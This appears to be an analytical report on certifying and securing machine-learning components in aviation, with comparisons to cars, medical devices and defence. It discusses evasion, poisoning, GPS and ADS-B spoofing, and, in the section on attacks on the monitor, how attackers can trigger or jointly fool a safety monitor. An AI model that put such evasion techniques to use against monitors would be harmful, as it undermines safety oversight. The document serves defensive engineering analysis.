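A secure aircraft design doesn't protect the office where contractors label images. The European Union regulates the security of organisations separately, in a set of rules called Part-IS. The first of its two regulations has applied since 16 October 2025 and covers companies that design or produce aircraft, among others. The second, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (European Commission, 2023), has applied since 22 February 2026 and covers airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and training schools, among others (Papageorgiou, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*, 2026).

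Each organisation needs an information security management system, a documented way of finding and treating information security risks that could affect aviation safety. The organisation must also detect, respond to and recover from incidents. The European Commission's list of duties includes internal and external reporting, rules for contracted security work, staff requirements and record-keeping.

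The detector manufacturer's assessment should include the computers that store and label images, the training environment and the server that distributes updates. The airline has to consider the equipment that loads those updates. Each company's security partly depends on the other's, so they need to examine the connections between them.

Part-IS also requires the authorities to run their own management systems and to keep information about the organisations they oversee confidential. Confidentiality is important for learned components because a certification file records the conditions in which the detector performs worst, and an attacker would want to know them.

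The regulation exempts some small operators, including those that fly only simple single-engine propeller aeroplanes with at most five passenger seats, by day under visual flight rules, and return to where they took off. Full compliance would be a heavy burden for them. But pilots who fly visually among gliders are obvious customers for the detector, and their security would depend largely on the manufacturer.

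Part-IS requires organisations to manage risk but does not specify how strongly a neural network must resist attack. A manufacturer could protect its data and computers well and still sell a detector that a printed pattern can fool. The authority therefore needs evidence about both the organisation and the product.

### Cars, medical devices and defence

Other fields combine the same kinds of evidence in different ways.

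| Field | Main security requirement | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, UN Regulation 155 | A certified management system for the manufacturer, then a risk assessment and tests for each vehicle type | The manufacturer monitors attacks and reports at least once a year |
| Medical devices, United States | Reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure | The manufacturer monitors vulnerabilities and supplies patches |
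| US defence | Authorisation of the system, with a security assessment of each model | The organisation monitors the system and reviews its security controls at least annually |

UN Regulation 155 sets requirements for both the carmaker's organisation and the vehicle. In countries that apply the regulation, a carmaker can't get a vehicle type approved until an authority has certified the company's cybersecurity management system. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the system must cover risks from suppliers. Like Part-IS, the regulation covers far more than AI and has no separate objectives for learned components.

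In 2022, Congress added section 524B to the main US law on drugs and medical devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that it requires manufacturers of "cyber devices" to demonstrate the reasonable assurance described in the table. The current FDA guidance dates from 3 February 2026, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Manufacturers must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the components and where each came from, as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported of the previous version of the guidance. This list helps a hospital find out whether a device contains a vulnerable software library, but it does not normally identify the images used to train a network.

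The US defence guide is the only one of the three written specifically for AI. It requires an authorisation to operate for the infrastructure that runs a model, but only a security assessment for the model itself. The results of that assessment go into the infrastructure's authorisation file. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation unless an authorising official decides that it changes the risk.

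This allows much faster updates than in civil aviation, where every new set of weights must be assured again. The separation works well for flaws in ordinary software, such as a library that lets an intruder take over the computer. It is less convincing for evasion and poisoning, which can make a model fail while the infrastructure works correctly. Vulnerability scanners search code for known flaws and wouldn't detect a poisoned set of weights. The guide also calls for the model's test results, but states that authorising officials are not responsible for its performance. Someone else therefore has to decide whether a model that passed its security assessment also performs safely under attack.

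The guide also gives the official more freedom to accept risk. If engineers can't correct a serious finding before deployment, the official can refuse authorisation or approve the system with a documented plan and a justification. A military organisation may reasonably accept a risk to carry out an urgent mission, but airline passengers have no comparable reason to do so.

### Attacks on the monitor

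A monitor that makes a learned component safer also gives attackers another target. Suppose a monitor switches the aircraft detector off whenever images differ too much from the training data. An attacker who can't hide an aircraft may be able to make the scene look strange enough to trigger the monitor. The attacker can then choose when the detector shuts down, even though the network and the monitor are both working correctly.

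A stricter monitor catches more evasion attacks but is easier to trigger deliberately. DoD describes a related danger for AI systems in general, in which attackers exploit the monitoring itself by sending queries that make it more expensive.

Attackers can also try to deceive the network and the monitor together, so that the monitor gives no protection. If both use the same camera image, one pattern might deceive both. If one uses a camera and the other a radar, the attacker has to deceive both sensors at the same time. Monitors that rely on GPS are vulnerable to false navigation signals.

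Ordinary security measures can also conflict with safety. Suppose the detector accepts images only if the camera proves its identity with a cryptographic key. This stops an intruder from inserting false images, but if the key expires or becomes corrupted, the detector rejects every genuine image. Safety engineers usually want a function to continue after a minor fault, while security engineers want a system to reject information it can't trust.

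The best compromise depends on the function. If an update has an invalid signature, the detector can reject it and keep running the approved version. If the camera fails its identity check, the warning version can display a message that warnings are unavailable. In the steering version, losing the images during an avoidance turn could be as dangerous as using false ones, so the designers would need another source of information.

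### Patching an approved system

Safety and security will probably conflict most often over patches. A security patch changes the configuration that the authority approved, so the manufacturer has to show that the change is safe before it can remove the vulnerability. The work this takes for the detector depends on what the patch changes.

| Change | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|
| Replace a signing key | Tests that the aircraft accepts genuine updates and rejects others |
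| Correct the program that reads camera images | Ordinary software tests, timing tests, and an image-by-image comparison of the network's outputs before and after |
| Retrain the network without poisoned images | The same new evidence as after any other retraining |
| Switch off automatic turns | Tests that the tone and symbol still work and that pilots know turns are off |

The second row matters more than it may seem, because a corrected program might round the brightness of some pixels differently and so give the network inputs slightly unlike those in its tests. For the same reason, DoD tells engineers to retest the model after they fix the infrastructure it runs on.

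European rules distinguish minor changes to an aircraft's design from major ones, which need more involvement from the authority. In the consultation on a new version of the security standard, EUROCAE (2024) said the standard could improve the guidance on this distinction, and wanted to define the minimum work required when a change introduces a security threat to an older product certified without security requirements. The new version, *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (EUROCAE, 2024), improves the discussion of change impact analysis and adds a questionnaire for assessing changes.

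In July 2026, AMC 20-42 still recognised the previous version of the standard, according to EASA's *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*. Manufacturers can propose the newer version as an alternative, but they can't assume that EASA will accept it.

Medical-device makers have more freedom, because the FDA typically doesn't need to review changes that only strengthen a device's cybersecurity. This covers a patch to a software library that leaves the device's function unchanged. Retraining a network to resist evasion attacks is harder to treat as purely a security change, because it may also alter the network's accuracy for ordinary patients.

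AI systems that find vulnerabilities make slow approval more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute has been tracking how quickly these systems are getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. In a hypothetical case, someone publishes a flaw in the program that reads camera images. The manufacturer needs 60 days to fix it and get approval, and airlines need another 30 to install the patch. If attackers need 120 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, every aircraft is patched a month before the attack is ready. If AI cuts those 120 days to 10, some aircraft are exposed for 80 days.

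Manufacturers can use the same AI systems to find flaws before they apply for certification, when corrections are cheapest. They will also find more flaws in products already in service, and each one may need a patch. Finding a flaw becomes faster, but the flight tests, data checks and reviews that follow a correction do not automatically speed up.

A manufacturer can prepare for this in the original design by separating the code that handles outside data from the neural network, so that most patches won't change the weights. It can also agree with the authority in advance on the tests for a routine patch, as medical-device makers do with a predetermined change control plan. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the manufacturer needs a temporary measure that works within hours. In the warning version, it can simply tell pilots to switch the detector off and look out of the window.

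## What new duties arise when software takes over a person's work?

Pilots can switch off a faulty detector and look out of the window, but this fallback disappears when there are no pilots on board. Aviation relies on people in this way far more than its software standards show. Most civil navigation and traffic signals carry no proof of who sent them, and neither do radio voice messages, so crews make up for this by noticing when something doesn't fit. A manufacturer that replaces the crew with software has to find out what the crew was checking and provide for those checks in some other way.

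### Checks that nobody wrote down

On 4 February 2023, in fog at Austin, Texas, a controller cleared a FedEx cargo jet to land and then cleared a Southwest airliner to take off from the same runway. The FedEx crew asked the controller to confirm their clearance, and he did. They kept looking ahead, saw the outline of the other aircraft and climbed away. The two aircraft came within 200 feet of each other. The clearance was genuine and the crew had heard it correctly, so software that checked only those two things would have continued the landing.

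Crews also notice when their navigation system gives a false position. In September 2023, false satellite signals disrupted the navigation of a Boeing 777 near Baghdad. The crew knew they were lost and asked the controller for the time and their position.

| Function | What the pilot checks unasked | Information this protects | Requirement that must replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing and avoiding traffic | Does the view outside match the display? | Presence and position of other aircraft | Compare each broadcast position with an independent sensor, and treat unconfirmed traffic as real unless avoiding it creates a danger |
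| Navigating | Do the compass, the clock and the ground agree with the satellite position? | The aircraft's own position and time | Compare the position with sources that don't use satellites, and state how long the aircraft can fly without them |
| Following instructions | Does this clearance make sense here, and does it sound like a controller? | Source, wording and good sense of the instruction | Authenticate the sender, reject altered or old messages, and query instructions that conflict with known traffic or terrain |
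| Handling the unexpected | Is there a smell, a vibration or a reading that can't be right? | Whether the system's own assumptions still hold | Detect departures from the approved conditions, and start a verified fallback in time |

The last row is the hardest to turn into a requirement, because nobody can list what the pilot might notice.

The manufacturer can start looking for these duties in the hazard assessment. When the detector only warns the pilot, a missed aircraft might count as a minor failure because the pilot still looks out. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same miss can lead directly to a collision. Engineers have to reassess every failure they had rated as less severe because the crew would help. They can also falsify one instrument in a simulator and observe how pilots discover it, or search incident reports for errors that crews caught. Neither method will produce a complete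 list, because pilots often can't explain what made them suspicious and seldom report a check that went smoothly.

### Is the position genuine?

Satellite-navigation signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft. A transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver calculates a false position (spoofing). Both have become common near conflict zones. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August. IATA, the airlines' trade body, counted 220% more losses of GPS signals in 2024 than in 2021. Six countries around the Baltic reported that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into one trend, but designers have to plan for interference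 on this scale as an operating condition. The FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to share more information about interference, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

One protection is a signed signal, which Europe's Galileo satellites have offered since July 2025. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, then reveals the key later. The receiver stores the code and checks it when the key arrives. By then, it is too late for a forger to use the key to sign false data for that period. Signing doesn't prevent jamming, or stop a forger from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. A delay of one microsecond makes a satellite appear 300 metres farther away, because radio waves travel 300 metres in that time.

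The aircraft therefore also needs to compare its satellite position with another source. An inertial system calculates position from measured accelerations and rotations, without outside signals, but its error can grow by about two nautical miles an hour, or one metre per second. The comparison exposes a sudden 50-kilometre jump in the satellite position. But if a spoofer shifts the position by only one metre per second, the difference looks like ordinary drift, and after ten minutes the aircraft is 600 metres off course. That could be harmless at cruising height but disastrous on the approach to a runway 45 metres wide. Many inertial systems also use GPS to correct themselves, so a false satellite position corrupts the inertial position too. Designers have to keep one estimate free of GPS corrections and use ground beacons or radar to limit its drift.

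The signals that report nearby air traffic have the same weakness. Aircraft broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, whose messages contain a code that reveals accidental corruption but nothing that proves who sent them. In 2012 Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon showed that cheap radio equipment could broadcast false reports of aircraft that didn't exist. False traffic can also arise without an attacker. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National airport received collision warnings about aircraft that weren't there, and a senator later attributed the warnings to government tests of counter-drone equipment.

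A camera-based detector can help check the broadcasts because it doesn't depend on them. If a message reports an aircraft one kilometre ahead in clear air and the camera finds nothing, the message may be false, or the camera may have missed a real aircraft, so the software shouldn't simply discard the message. A pilot in doubt would keep looking and leave extra room, and the requirement has to specify equivalent behaviour for the software.

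### Instructions that arrive intact

In 2016, a man in Melbourne used a radio to impersonate air traffic control, and an airliner abandoned its landing. Text messages between controllers and aircraft reduce misunderstandings, but a simple checksum protects them only against accidental damage. A 32-bit checksum misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases, but a forger who alters the message can calculate the matching checksum. The message therefore needs a code that depends on a secret key. It also needs a time or a sequence number, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order to descend and resend it an hour later.

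Software using these methods would have accepted the clearance at Austin. To catch that kind of mistake, it has to compare the instruction with what its sensors detect and be able to query the controller. It also needs a rule for contradictory instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. They hit another aircraft that was descending on its own system's advice, and 71 people died.

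Driverless cars also need to recognise by sight who has the authority to direct them. The British government's draft safety principles include detecting and safely responding to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials, according to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). A driver judges whether the person waving in the road is a police officer from the uniform, the patrol car and the accident behind them. Software has to make the same judgement without letting everyone in a yellow jacket stop the car.

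### When a remote operator is needed most

If the software can ask a remote operator for help, the radio link becomes part of the safety case. An availability of 99.9% allows either one six-minute outage every 100 hours or a 3.6-second interruption every hour. Two light aircraft approaching head-on from three kilometres apart have only 25 seconds before they meet. A six-minute outage could last through the whole encounter, whereas a 3.6-second interruption would still leave the operator most of that time to help. The link requirement must therefore limit how long an outage can last and how long both ends take to notice it.

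Signal delay matters less than people often suppose, because the operator probably takes much longer to understand the picture than the signal takes to travel. Video sent through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up takes about 0.24 seconds to reach the operator, and the command takes as long to return. The two aircraft get 58 metres closer in that time.

A single event, such as a storm or a jammer, can also cause link failures and requests for help in many vehicles at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent remote staff requests for confirmation. The requests piled up, and cars waited in the streets. Suppose one person supports 20 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each answer takes a minute. That person has 20 minutes of work an hour. If every car sends ten requests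 in an hour, the work grows to 200 minutes and needs more than three people.

### Reconstructing what the software did

After an accident, investigators can interview a surviving pilot and listen to what the crew said to each other. When software made the decisions, they depend on records that someone had to specify beforehand. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that establishing whether the driving system or a person was in control is fundamental to British insurance claims. The manufacturer's recordings for monitoring the detector in service would also have to include every command, the results of any checks on position and authenticity, and all images instead of only those that led to an alert.

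Images take a lot of space. A camera with 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, at one byte per pixel and ten images a second, produces

12 million × 10 × 3,600 = 432 billion bytes

an hour. Ordinary video compression would shrink this greatly, but it changes the pixels slightly, and small changes can alter a network's output. Investigators who replay the compressed video might find that the detector works perfectly. The designers could keep the last half-hour unaltered, about 216 gigabytes, and compress the rest.

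The record needs protection too. Spoofed satellite time signals can put events in the wrong order, so the recorder needs its own clock. A manufacturer may also benefit if data goes missing. If the recorder signs each entry together with a digest of the previous entry, deleting or editing an entry later leaves a detectable break in the chain of digests.

### A person nominally in charge

A company could try to avoid many of these duties by leaving a person in charge. Boeing's 737 MAX shows why this works only if the person can catch the failure. MCAS, a conventional software function, pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise the effect and counteract it, if necessary with a procedure they already knew. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic,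 the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, so it moved about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reached its full 2.5 degrees in just over nine. If the pilots trimmed the nose up again, MCAS could repeat the movement five seconds later. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the outcome catastrophic.

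US accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, had reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, the same fault set off several other warnings at once, which the test pilots never had to deal with. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later made MCAS compare two sensors and limited it to one activation per event.

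MCAS required pilots who were already flying the aircraft to respond quickly. People who supervise automation that nearly always works face a different difficulty, because they often miss its failures. In an experiment that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, volunteers did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored simulated engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some volunteers a computer aid that failed to report certain events that the instruments clearly showed. Volunteers without the aid responded to 97% of those events, and volunteers with it responded to 59%.

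These volunteers were mostly students at simple simulators, so the percentages don't apply to airline crews. But both experiments suggest that supervisors can become less useful as they come to trust the system. Even people who know they must take over may need a long time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. The slowest took longer than the 25 seconds before the two aircraft meet.

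A manufacturer that relies on a person to supervise its software has to test whether that person can do so, just as it tests any other requirement. The tests should use ordinary users and realistic faults that occur after long uneventful periods. The manufacturer also has to give the supervisor trustworthy information. For example, if a false satellite signal causes an error in a traffic display, a pilot can't detect the error by checking the display against the same signal.

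### Remote oversight and no oversight

EASA wants a human "in the loop" to have a workable role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and says that simply placing someone there isn't enough. It tells authorities to ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. The proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper covers operations in which the person is remotely present or absent.

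An unsigned blog post, mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of the paper, which will not be binding law even in its final version. The post describes two arrangements intended to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a person keeping watch.

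Remote oversight depends on a chain of events. Suppose the system raises an alert in 90% of dangerous situations, the link works in 99% of those, and the operator then responds correctly and in time in 80%. The arrangement prevents

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 71%

of the accidents. A nearly perfect link would raise this only to 72%. The first figure is the most troublesome, because a detector that misses a glider has no reason to raise an alert. The pilot who used to look out didn't wait for one.

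Delegating oversight to software removes the problem of human attention, but someone has to write down what an attentive person would have noticed, including the unstated checks in the table. Like any monitor, the oversight system also needs its own sensors and methods.

### Who answers for the driving?

When software does the flying or driving, the law must also make someone responsible for it. EASA's questions for authorities include who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is unusually explicit about this for road vehicles. Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. According to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, a company can take this role only if it has a good reputation, sound finances and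 the ability to carry out its duties.

The Act then distinguishes vehicles that need a "user-in-charge" from those that don't. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so, because the self-driving feature is engaged. If a vehicle can drive the whole journey alone, it doesn't need a user-in-charge. Instead, a licensed operator keeps it roadworthy and responds to incidents.

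| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The authorised entity, which may face regulatory sanctions |
| The tyres are bald | The user-in-charge, or the operator if there is none |
| The car demands that the person take over, and the person lets the time run out | The user-in-charge, for the driving from then on |
| An empty car breaks down and blocks a road | The operator |

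Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge has immunity only for offences that arise from the way the vehicle is driven. For other purposes, the law still treats that person as the driver.

The Act also prevents a company from calling a vehicle self-driving while relying on someone to watch it. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This definition fits the experiments on supervision. The handover to a user-in-charge remains a weak point. The draft safety principles don't cover it, though the government intends to cover it elsewhere in the rules.

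Most of this system isn't operating yet. Part 5 of the Act, which governs permits for automated passenger services, has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including the authorisation of vehicles. The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and in late September insurers were still waiting for the next consultation, on the wider framework. Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road* reports that the government has already asked for views on how to license operators and regulate remote driving.

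Uber and the British company Wayve opened London's first paid robotaxi service on 3 September, but it doesn't use the new scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars run under private-hire licences. A licensed driver has to sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and answer for the whole journey, even while the software drives. No company in London had completed the first stage of the permit process for driverless services. This arrangement makes liability clear, but as the software improves, these drivers will find it harder to stay alert for its rare mistakes.

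### As good as a person, or as reliable as equipment?

The authority also has to decide how well the software must perform. It can require the software to match a competent human or to meet the failure-rate limits for aviation equipment.

The British draft and the UN regulation both use a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some opponents wanted a higher standard because machines don't get tired or drunk. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The government also expects a higher standard to delay the safety benefits, and argues that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted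 or intoxicated.

Britain plans to judge automated driving mainly by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Two public agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. This makes the standard easy to understand, and people in six public workshops readily described good driving in these terms. But a driving test is short, and it works for people because examiners can assume, for example, that a candidate who stops for a pedestrian will also recognise one in a carnival costume. They can't assume this of a neural network. The government also decided not to include cyber resilience as a separate principle, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, so a car could drive perfectly in every test and still need separate evidence that it rejects false signals.

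Aviation authorities start from failure rates. Even for medium-risk drones, EASA's rules set assurance levels, which its *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) links to a maximum rate of loss of control. EASA also insists that AI must not lower safety expectations. The strongest reason for this approach is that a software error can appear in every copy at once, whereas 200 pilots with different weaknesses will not all miss gliders on the same day because of a snowfall.

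For seeing and avoiding traffic, however, the two standards differ greatly. In flight tests that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 1991, pilots without a traffic alert spotted an approaching aircraft in 36 of 64 encounters, or 56%. Suppose an aircraft is on a collision course once in 100,000 flight hours and only its own lookout can prevent the collision.

| Lookout | Share of aircraft missed | Collisions per flight hour |
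|---|---|---|
| Pilot without an alert | 44% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Detector that finds 95% | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Detector that meets the catastrophic limit | 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ |

The detector in the second row is about nine times as good a lookout as the pilot, but it exceeds the limit by a factor of 500. If an authority rejected the detector for exceeding the limit, the job would stay with the pilot, who is worse at it.

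However, the comparison makes the detector look better than it is, because it covers only one part of the pilot's work. It leaves out handling unusual clearances, false positions and smoke in the cabin. It also leaves out false turns by the version that steers the aircraft. Pilots' poor eyesight doesn't excuse those turns, and the equipment standard is a better way to judge them.

Engineers who design collision avoidance for drones already make a similar comparison by calculating a risk ratio, the probability of a collision with the system divided by the probability without it. According to the summary in mefby.vercel.app, EASA's latest proposal would let applicants lower the required assurance level by one step if they demonstrate a net safety benefit, but never for the most catastrophic failures. That division seems reasonable. The authority can judge missed aircraft against pilots' performance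 and hold false turns to the failure rate for equipment, provided the comparison with pilots covers everything they did.
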